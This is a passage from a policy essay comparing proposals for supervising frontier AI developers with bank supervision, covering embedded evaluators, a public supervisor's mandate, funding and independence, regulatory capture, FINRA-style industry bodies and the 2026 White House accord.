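The open standard can also lead to inconsistent treatment, which the fixed rule avoids. A second developer with the same test result might have a more relaxed supervisor and release its model unchanged. And if no official reads the report, the public is no better off than under the rule.

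### Principles first and rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) takes an intermediate position, treating principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum. A principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and are useful when the regulator does not know exactly which behaviour would achieve its aim.

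They recommend that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and urgently build up officials' expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. Some could be rules from the start, and a duty to report surprising test results seems a good candidate. In the voice example, the developer would have to tell officials about the imitation within, say, three days, and the officials would use their judgement about what to do next.

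The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects them might reasonably prefer more rules. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public's. They also assume that developers can cope with uncertain requirements, and that regulators, despite their limited expertise and information, are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

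Broad standards rely mainly on supervisors being able to assess a company's judgement. Supervisors can plausibly do this when a company explains a decision it has already made, because they can ask for evidence and look for gaps. This is less plausible when the judgement depends on a technical result that only the company's own researchers understand. Close oversight under a principle therefore needs at least as much expertise as oversight under a rule, even though a government can pass the principle sooner.

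### Objections to discretion

Critics of discretion argue that a company should be able to find out what the law requires before officials punish it. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in 2020 that bank supervision "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". Conti-Brown and Vanatta, who quote him, call supervision an uneasy truce between strict legal rules and unrestrained government power. They think the law's vagueness is deliberate, because officials need flexibility to prevent a crisis.

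The objection has more force for AI than for banking. Tarullo argues that capital and other numerical rules now reflect society's choice of how much risk of bank failure to accept in return for lending. Supervisors have the narrower job of stopping banks from undermining that choice, for example by taking risks that the ratios miss. AI has no equivalent rules, so an AI supervisor who delayed a model would be deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for the technology. Elected legislators should make at least part of that decision, perhaps by naming the harms that matter most and the degree of risk that justifies a delay. Woods, who defends supervisory judgement, also thinks clear rules are essential. Without them, companies would not know what regulators expect, and legislators would find it hard to hold regulators to account.

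Vague standards also allow officials to coerce companies without going to court. A developer that wanted to stay on good terms with its supervisor might accept an unreasonable demand, and nobody outside would know. The AI oversight plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would let officials issue emergency orders subject to prompt judicial review. That review would protect a company from a bad order but not from informal pressure. An AI supervisor could also publish its manuals, as the OCC did for the first time with its guidance on matters requiring attention, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). But leaving supervision out of the law would not end informal pressure. The restrictions on Anthropic's newest systems in June 2026 ended through private negotiation, with no supervisory statute to limit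 what officials could ask.

Supervisors may also use their discretion badly. Senior officials cannot easily see whether an examiner has understood a complicated bank, so they impose standard procedures. Tarullo argues that this discourages the judgement that justifies having supervisors. Examiners can then miss the main danger while burdening the bank with unnecessary demands. He bases this concern partly on the handling of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, and partly on how the agencies are organised. Examiners may also defer to the company, especially if it might later hire them at much higher pay.

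Wills's paper lists remedies, including a person assigned to argue the opposite case and examinations that compare one issue across several companies. The comparisons look useful for AI, because an official who had seen how four developers decided whether to release a model would find it easier to recognise a poor decision by a fifth. But Tarullo expects modest reforms to bank supervision to help only slightly, and thinks AI tools may be the best hope of improving it.

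Supervisors who can see a company's secrets also become a target for spies and hackers. The essay suggests that officials inspect a model's internal workings at the company's offices and never take away a copy of its weights. It also says they will probably have little need for the company's training algorithms, which are among its most valuable secrets. These limits would reduce the damage from a break-in at the agency, but officials would still need to keep notes, and a file describing how testers defeated a model's safeguards would be useful to an attacker even without the model.

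### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to put independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman soon endorsed the idea for OpenAI, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Anthropic would pay for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

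The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, goes further. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

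Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters earlier reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

Unlike a bank examiner, who usually keeps findings secret but can start the process that leads to a binding order, METR can publish its findings but cannot order anything. If it found the voice imitation in the earlier example, it could warn Anthropic's staff and then the public, but the company could release the model anyway. Publicity may still work, since customers and legislators read such reports, and it gives outsiders evidence that bank supervision normally withholds. But it relies on the company caring about the reaction, and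 a report published after release may come too late. Anthropic also chose its evaluators and wrote the terms, and no law prevents it from choosing others or narrowing their access.

OpenAI had made less progress by October, when it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had also just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that account, and outsiders do not have enough evidence to decide who is right. Even so, the dispute exposes a weakness in voluntary access. A bank supervisor has legal authority to question a bank's staff, while an embedded evaluator depends on employees who may be unsure what their employer allows them to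 say.

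## The mandate, funding and independence of a public AI supervisor

Anthropic and OpenAI can end their arrangements with outside evaluators, but they could not dismiss a public agency created by statute. To create one, Congress would have to decide which dangers it should prevent, where its money comes from and who can fire its leaders. Two proposals from 2026 answer some of these questions, and both use bank supervision as their starting point.

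### Two proposed agencies

In a May 2026 Wall Street Journal op-ed, the Wharton School professors Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) say they prefer bank-style supervision of AI to a regulator like the FDA or product-safety laws. A hostile blog post, A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere*, quotes what is evidently the same article. The professors argue that banks are too complex for legislated rules alone and "too dynamic for one-time approval", and that the leading AI companies are similar. Industry fees could fund their agency. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some insulation from daily political pressure. Conti-Brown discussed the idea again in August in a podcast, Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026).

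Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposed in the Financial Times in September that Congress create an "Office of AI Supervision" to turn the law's requirements into binding rules. Each frontier developer would have a team of technically trained supervisors, who would follow a model from its early design and run stress tests. Lead examiners would move to another company after three years. Hughes does not say who would pay for the office or who could dismiss its head. The Wharton design fills some of the gaps in his proposal.

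Hughes contrasts his office with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that OpenAI partly supports. The bill would make the largest AI companies hire federally accredited assessors to review their safety continuously. He objects that it includes no resident supervisors and no public body that oversees the developers directly. He also compares the assessors to credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could try another.

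*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) makes the opposing case. Hadfield has long favoured what she calls regulatory markets. As Mehta describes them, the government licenses private regulators, which compete to oversee developers, while officials set the outcomes and audit the regulators. The threat of losing its licence could discourage a private regulator from going easy on its clients. But officials would have to recognise lax reviews, which is difficult without examiners of their own.

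Developers would pay their overseers under both the FRONTIER Act and Hughes's plan. The important difference is that a developer could choose its assessor under the Act, while the office would assign the team under Hughes's plan.

### A narrow or a broad mandate

An article in Lawfare favours a narrow mandate covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, advanced cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and threats from AI systems acting autonomously, but not problems such as job loss and copyright. Wills argues that extra duties add to the regulatory burden and draw attention away from the most serious risks. Staffing is another reason for a narrow mandate, because someone who can judge a test of whether an AI system helps with biological weapons has no special skill in employment law.

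A narrow mandate also limits officials' discretion. If the statute lets them demand changes wherever they see a risk of serious harm, its definition of harm is the main limit on what they can demand. If that definition covers only catastrophic harm, a company could challenge an order about a chatbot's political slant as unrelated to catastrophe.

The main drawback of a catastrophe-only mandate is that tests may reveal dangers that fall under another agency's authority. For example, a supervisor might read in a test report that a model can imitate a relative on the telephone, foresee a wave of fraud and have no power to delay the release. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the supervisor to pass the finding to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer fraud. That seems better than giving one agency every AI problem, although it works only if the FTC acts quickly.

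Congress may not keep a supervisor's mandate narrow. At the launch of his history of bank supervision, recorded in Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), Conti-Brown said that legislators have repeatedly responded to crises by calling in the supervisors, shouting at them for failing and then passing a law that widens their discretion.

Another question is whether an AI supervisor should also promote the industry. US experience with combining the two roles is mostly discouraging. The Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to handle regulation. In 1996, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties after a fatal crash raised doubts about its oversight of a low-cost airline.

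The same problem affects the most obvious candidate to supervise AI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities. The administration refocused it on standards and innovation in 2025, and Mehta warns that any duty to report safety problems would compete with that priority. CAISI also has no power to enforce such reporting. Other candidates have different weaknesses. In a Lawfare article on which agency could oversee an industry body, Thomas notes that the SEC has unmatched experience of such oversight but lacks the technical expertise and security-clearance arrangements to evaluate models.

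However, an agency that hears only about dangers may give too little weight to the benefits lost through delay. Since 2023, Britain's prudential regulator has had a secondary duty to support growth and competitiveness, but only where this is compatible with keeping firms sound. An AI statute could similarly require officials to consider a model's benefits before delaying it, while leaving the promotion of American AI to the rest of the Commerce Department.

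### Fees instead of annual appropriations

Most US agencies depend on money that Congress votes them each year, but the bank supervisors have their own income. The OCC charges the banks it supervises, mainly according to their size. The FDIC relies on the premiums that banks pay for deposit insurance, and the Federal Reserve covers its costs from its own income, much of it interest on the bonds it owns. A senator who resents an examination therefore cannot use the next budget to punish the examiners. The NRC recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, but Congress still sets its budget.

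The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis, asks the Federal Reserve each year for the money it needs, up to a legal cap. Payday lenders argued in court that this violated the constitutional rule that public money can be spent only under an appropriation made by law, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2022. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed that decision, seven to two. It held that an appropriation need only be a law that identifies a source of public money and authorises spending for stated purposes. A statute that funded an AI supervisor through fees on developers and stated what the fees could be spent on would probably pass this test.

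The bureau's later history shows that independent funding gives limited protection, because an agency's leaders can decline the money and Congress can reduce it. In 2025 the bureau's acting head, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the quarter. Later that year Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half.

The sums are small for AI. Suppose an agency puts 20 examiners at each of five developers, 100 in all, and that benefits, support staff, secure offices and computing double the salary bill. The last column is based on combined annual revenue of $100bn for the five, a cautious figure now that the largest each take in tens of billions.

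| Average salary | Salaries | Total cost | Equal fee for each developer | Share of $100bn revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $20m | $40m | $8m | 0.04% |
| $500,000 | $50m | $100m | $20m | 0.1% |
| $1m | $100m | $200m | $40m | 0.2% |
| $2m | $200m | $400m | $80m | 0.4% |

The figure in the first row is close to the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Bank agencies already set their own, higher scales, and an AI agency would need at least that freedom. Good examiners are worth paying for. The *Los Angeles Times* op-ed *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) warns that review by people who don't know what to look for can be "worse than nothing". It favours peer review by the industry, and argues that companies are unlikely to lend their key employees but that enough concerned engineers would probably join for a good salary. The table leaves out the cost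 of computing, which could exceed the cost of staff if officials wanted to rerun a developer's most demanding tests on their own computers.

Equal fees would be unfair to a small developer. At an average salary of $1m, the $40m fee would be 10% of revenue for a company that earned $400m, and less than 0.1% for one that earned $60bn. A fee proportional to revenue would solve that problem, but the agency would then depend on the $60bn company for $120m of its $200m budget.

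The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, illustrates the risk of a supervisor depending on one company for much of its revenue. It got between 12% and 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual, according to a 2011 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Its examiners recorded serious lending problems at the bank for years, but the agency rated it fundamentally sound until 2008, the year it failed. Congress then abolished the agency. Many things went wrong at Washington Mutual, and the fees may not have been decisive. Even so, if five developers funded an AI supervisor equally, each would provide 20% of its budget. Congress could reduce their leverage by fixing the fees in law several years ahead and letting the agency keep a reserve, so that it would not have to dismiss examiners if a company left or shrank.

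### Presidential control after Trump v. Slaughter

For most of the past century, Congress could create agencies whose leaders the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming she had done anything wrong. The central question in her lawsuit, *Trump v. Slaughter*, was whether such protection unconstitutionally limits the president's control of the executive branch.

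In July 2026, Thomas wrote in Lawfare that formal independence was "no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another as supervisor". A new AI agency cannot count on a clause that protects its head from dismissal, which makes the Wharton professors' choice of removable leaders look realistic. The Federal Reserve may be an exception. In a related order in May 2025, the Court described it as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with roots in the country's first national banks, a history that an AI agency would not share.

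Some protection remains. The Senate must confirm a permanent successor, though presidents can often fill a vacancy for months with an acting official. Courts can overturn an order that has no reasonable basis. Civil service law protects career examiners from being fired for political reasons, but the Trump administration has moved to put many career employees who influence policy into a category with weaker protection. Under Thomas's plan, independence would come from the industry body's nonprofit board, whose members the president could not remove.

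It isn't obvious that more independence would be better, since voters can at least remove a president. But presidents have their own reasons to interfere. Conti-Brown told the Brookings audience that some presidents want bad banks to suffer because it makes them look good, but that "much more often" they want to spare bad banks to avoid a crisis. A president who had promised an AI boom might similarly prefer not to hear about a dangerous model.

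Swings in federal AI policy in 2026 suggest how unstable direct political control can be. In an op-ed, *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, the Democratic congressman Liccardo (2026) recounts that the administration first proposed to penalise states that regulated AI safety, then suggested a federal scheme to block unsafe models, and quickly backed away from it. Companies and examiners would find it hard to plan around a policy that changed this fast.

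One way to apply the Wharton professors' idea of insulated staff is to separate policy from findings. The president's appointee could decide how strict the agency should be, while career examiners decided whether a test showed that a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen. The statute could require the examiners to sign their findings and the agency to tell Congress when its head overruled one. A determined president could still have a finding overruled, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

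### Capture by money and by outlook

Regulatory capture occurs when officials serve the companies they regulate at the public's expense. The motive can be financial, typically when an examiner goes easy on a firm that might later hire her. Officials who spend their days with a company's staff can also come to see the world as the company does. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and it can affect people who would never take a bribe.

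Lucca, Seru and Trebbi's *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) used published career histories to track US bank regulators as they moved between government and the private sector. More of them left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks simply reward leniency, and it suggests that banks pay for people who understand demanding rules. But the study covers broad flows of workers, so it cannot rule out favours in particular cases.

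US law generally bars senior examiners who leave a federal bank agency from taking a paid job for a year with a bank they recently examined, but they can join that bank's competitor. This gap would be serious for AI, because an examiner who had seen one developer's safeguards and research plans could carry them to a rival. A ban covering every supervised developer would protect the secrets but put off recruits, who would have few other employers at that level. The agency could pay former examiners during the ban. If ten left each year on salaries of $500,000, a year's pay for each would cost $5m, or 5% of the $100m budget in the table.

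Capture by outlook is harder to measure, but finance has produced clear examples. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its supervision, and he found its staff too deferential to the banks. A whistleblower later revealed what Conti-Brown calls "quite cozy" discussions between the New York Fed and Goldman Sachs. At the hearings that followed, Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted supervisors to act like police officers, while the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, compared them to fire wardens, who put out the fire before asking who caused it. Conti-Brown thinks supervision has room for both. An AI supervisor could not rely mainly on Dudley's approach, because some AI harms might be irreversible.

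Rotation is the usual remedy. The OCC limits a lead examiner to five years at one bank, and Hughes prefers three because AI changes so fast. But if an examiner needs a year to learn how a company works, they would be less than fully productive for a third of a three-year term, compared with a fifth of a five-year term. Rotating only the lead examiner, as Hughes proposes, keeps some of that knowledge in the team, and old knowledge loses value anyway in a fast-moving field. The agency would also have to trust the new lead not to reveal one developer's secrets to the next.

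There is some evidence that changing examiners affects how a bank is rated. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered US banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal supervisors downgraded these banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Because the study compares agencies, it does not show that rotating individual examiners within one agency would have the same effect.

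That result also bears on whether AI needs more than one supervisor. American Affairs' *The Politics of Bank Supervision* describes how Marriner Eccles, Federal Reserve chair under Franklin Roosevelt, pressed the president to give the Fed sole charge of federal bank supervision. He failed, and three agencies still share the work. Conti-Brown defends the overlap because each agency looks for something different. The FDIC, for example, is protective of its insurance fund. There are probably too few qualified people to staff three AI agencies, but a small second team that rechecked a sample of the main agency's findings might give much of the benefit.

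Office arrangements could also help protect a supervisor's independence. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, while the OCC stations examiners inside large banks. Hughes's resident teams would learn more from casual conversation but would be more exposed to the company's view of itself. A compromise would be to keep the team in a government office and send it to the developer for inspections that need direct access to a model.

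### A government that misuses its access

Capture makes a supervisor too friendly to a company. Officials might also use their access and authority for purposes unrelated to safety.

The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, claimed that New York's superintendent of financial services had pressed insurers and banks to stop doing business with it, and had offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if that insurer cooperated. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that these claims, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An AI supervisor would have similar leverage. It could hint that a developer's next release would go more smoothly if the developer's chatbot criticised the president less.

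The federal government also buys and uses the models it would supervise. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House request that Anthropic not widen access to Mythos, one of its most capable models. One concern was that the model's hacking abilities might reach the wrong people, and another was that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve both the government and additional customers. The first concern is about safety, but the second is about the government's own access as a customer, and a supervisor who answered to the same president would find it hard to separate them. Different parts of the government can also disagree. According to Liccardo, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency was installing it on classified networks.

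When the government restricted Anthropic in June, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a sound precaution. The government cited national security, but according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Anthropic replied that rival models could do what had worried officials. The article also says officials had shown almost none of their evidence. A permanent supervisor might have made the dispute easier to settle, because its examiners would already have known how Anthropic's model compared with its rivals.

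A Plebe's Site argues that the government is bad at keeping out Chinese hackers, and that its employees leak confidential financial information about people they dislike. The second charge has some basis. In 2024 a court sentenced an Internal Revenue Service contractor to five years in prison for leaking the tax records of Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. The post also blames examiners for missing simple mistakes at banks that failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, one of those banks, found instead that supervisors had identified many of the weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

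Congress could limit abuse by restricting what officials may do with what they learn. The statute could bar the supervisor from passing a developer's information to agencies that buy its models, and from using it to seek changes in the political views a model expresses. It could also require a written reason for every order and let an inspector general read the examiners' messages with the White House. Sharing information with intelligence agencies is the difficult case. If an examiner found that a model could break into foreign power grids, the NSA would want to know, partly to defend American grids and partly to use the technique. A complete ban on sharing would be unsafe, so the law would probably have to allow warnings for defence and require a court's permission for any other use.

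## Industry-run standards bodies on the FINRA model

Some proposals would give the supervision of frontier AI to a private organisation that the AI industry pays for and partly runs, modelled on FINRA, the body that polices US brokers. They try to avoid two problems with a public supervisor, which are that it would have to pay engineers far more than the usual federal salary and that the president could dismiss its head.

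### How a self-regulatory organisation works

Congress first allowed brokers to set up a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) of this kind in 1938. A firm that wants to sell securities to the American public generally has to join FINRA, so it cannot escape a rule by resigning. Members' fees pay for most of FINRA's work. FINRA drafts its own rules but files them with the SEC, which invites public comment and normally has to approve a rule before it takes effect.

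A broker whom FINRA fines for misleading customers about a bond can ask for a hearing, then appeal to a higher panel inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Thomas notes that Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

Most of FINRA's rules concern conduct, such as what brokers may tell customers, what they may recommend and how much they may charge. The capital rule for brokers is mainly meant to let a failing broker close and return its customers' securities, which it must keep separate from its own. A failing bank cannot do the same with its customers' deposits because it has lent them out.

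Copying FINRA would therefore bring in few of the tools that keep banks solvent. Thomas's design, the most detailed so far, has no capital requirement, bond or stress test. An AI body might also have only five members, while FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and depends little on any one of them.

### From Thomas's first article to the Treasury plan

Thomas proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* (April 2026). He argued that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would have funded its next model. He pointed to Anthropic, which had recently dropped a safety guarantee because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors raced ahead. A rule that bound every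 developer would remove much of that disadvantage.

In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal oversight, and Google's adopted the FINRA structure. Hassabis followed with a personal essay on 14 July and told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, companies would submit their models voluntarily at first, and review would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

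Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported on the plan that Bessent had helped to develop. The report, reprinted in Claims Journal, describes an attempt to satisfy AI companies as well as Wall Street, which feared AI-assisted hacking. Both industries would help set the standards. President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and it was unclear which tests the body would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

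Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's proposal, as did Altman and Elon Musk. Agreement among rivals could make a body easier to set up, but it is poor evidence that the body would be strict, because companies have good reason to prefer a regulator they help to run.

### Thomas's design

In April, Thomas wanted every member company to have a seat on the board. In a fuller plan published on 30 July, he instead wants developers to elect a smaller number of industry governors, because that would make it harder for a single firm to push through a rule that mainly hurt its rivals. Independent governors, who could have no material business with a member, would outnumber industry governors by two or three.

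FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so industry governors who voted together would need only two public governors to win. The same is true of a board with seven independents and five industry governors. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from the public's priorities. On either board, two public members with such conflicts could be enough to give industry a majority.

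Thomas's main protection is the way governors are chosen. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, who would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independents. The supervising agency could veto a candidate. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but his procedure would also let three of five industry governors block anyone they expected to be strict.

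Once the body had written enough rules to satisfy the law, it would have little reason to write more. To address this, Thomas combines powers from two existing agencies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the grid reliability organisation to propose a standard on a specific matter, but it cannot punish an inadequate response. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the self-regulatory organisations it oversees. Thomas's proposed AI agency could request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was poor.

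Suppose officials learn that new models can find flaws in the software that controls power stations. They might give the body 90 days to propose a rule. If it proposed only a warning label, the agency could publish a stricter rule requiring developers to limit access to that ability. The agency would have to give reasons, stay within the subjects listed in the statute and defend the rule in court if a developer challenged it. Thomas expects that companies would usually rather draft a serious rule themselves than have officials write one.

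The body would enforce its rules mostly through examinations. Staff who had not designed the tests would audit how each developer chose its data, trained its models and monitored them after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even for internal use only. The body would try to settle disputes by getting the problem fixed, and a developer could appeal a formal decision to the board, the agency and then a federal court. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models to the agency.

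Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost to their customers. He assumes a good AI engineer is paid $1m a year. If customers spent $200bn a year on computing for AI, a 0.1% levy would raise $200m, enough for 100 such engineers if other costs equalled their salaries. A developer that bought a quarter of the computing would bear $50m of this. The levy therefore spreads the cost better than a fee based on developers' revenue. But Google and Amazon both sell computing power and develop models, so they would still pay a good part of the levy themselves.

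Foreign developers would have to follow the body's rules without a vote. The law would forbid cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model that the body had not certified. The agency, not the body, would make the rules for open-weight models, and it could keep a register of those that had passed publicly funded tests. A company that used one would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still get an unregistered model, but he accepts this because business use accounts for most of the volume and, he thinks, much of the risk. That reasoning is weak for biological weapons, where the danger might come from one individual.

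### Capture by the largest developers

Critics mainly object that the companies would end up regulating themselves. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included ARI, Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, allows self-regulatory bodies a narrow role but says they cannot replace public oversight.

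Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would move this into a formal process that includes outsiders. That is a fair point, although an SRO would also give companies a vote, which lobbying does not. He would have the agency decide which companies must join, because incumbents could otherwise set the membership rules to suit themselves. He expects members to support enforcement because each will want its rivals examined. With only five members, however, each would know that a rival it judges might soon judge its own model, so they might go easy on one another.

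The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that only non-industry funds pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies pay for shared testing tools. This addresses capture more directly than adding one or two independent governors would. But it would lose some of the advantage Thomas sees in an SRO, that people inside the industry can write rules faster and more expertly than officials.

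### Constitutional limits and the agency's expertise

The US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Under this principle, called private nondelegation, a private body can help regulate only if a government agency stays in charge.

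Courts are still working out how much control a government agency must have over an industry-run regulator. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the horse racing body because the Federal Trade Commission could not change its rules. Congress gave the commission that power about six weeks later. In 2024 another appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

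Thomas's agency would approve every rule and could enforce the rules itself, which should answer much of the constitutional objection. But blocking a developer's main product might hurt it almost as much as expulsion hurts a broker. If courts saw it that way, the agency would have to review the decision before it took effect, and it would need staff who could tell whether the industry body's testers were right. An industry body reduces the number of experts the government has to hire, but officials still need to understand the tests to approve them responsibly.

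For this reason Thomas would build the agency around CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, instead of the SEC, and separate CAISI's evaluation work from the standards institute that houses it. He thinks a new independent agency would be the cleanest choice but could take years to set up.

### Voluntary membership and opposition to any regulator

Brokers must join FINRA, but Hassabis would start with voluntary membership. Thomas also suggests a voluntary first stage, because Congress may be slow. The president could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to sponsor an agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust lawsuits. Federal agencies could then limit their purchases to developers that met the resulting standards.

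If a company loses ground to rivals by being careful, as he argues, it is most likely to skip a voluntary review when a competitor is about to release something better. Federal purchasing rules would help only with developers that want the government's business.

Other critics want no new regulator. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 in July, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, blamed its success on calls for government approval of models and said America was "tying itself in knots". But the United States had no approval requirement at the time, and a few weeks of restrictions in June can hardly explain that success. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

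Lorica would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. He thinks developers should not write their own rules, although regulators will need their technical advice. If private firms are to test models, he prefers that they follow Underwriters Laboratories, which has long used independent standards to test how products fail.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House adopted a much looser arrangement than an SRO. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Each promised to set up an internal team to monitor what its models can do, work with an outside auditor and appoint an independent committee to oversee the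 team. Trump called the accord morally binding and praised self-regulation, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

Like the system public companies use to check their accounts, the accord relies on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. US law also provides for a public body that inspects public companies' auditors, but the accord has no equivalent. It also lacks a common rulebook, compulsory membership and an agency with power to approve rules or hear appeals. No one would be responsible for noticing if one company's auditor accepted a weaker test than another's.

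On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton oversaw FINRA as chair of the SEC from 2017 to 2020, but the Force's role is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. It is due to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

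The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October. The task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI, deal with the Force and advise on legislation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Neither body sets safety standards for developers.

Administration officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates. The companies are to form their teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" for their board committees to review compliance by that date too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but the White House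 announced no penalty for missing them.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would have competing private firms, rather than one industry body, check developers. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license these firms, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. Each applicant would submit its testing methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The largest developers, defined by revenue and spending, would have to hire a licensed firm to assess them continually, including any models they use only internally.

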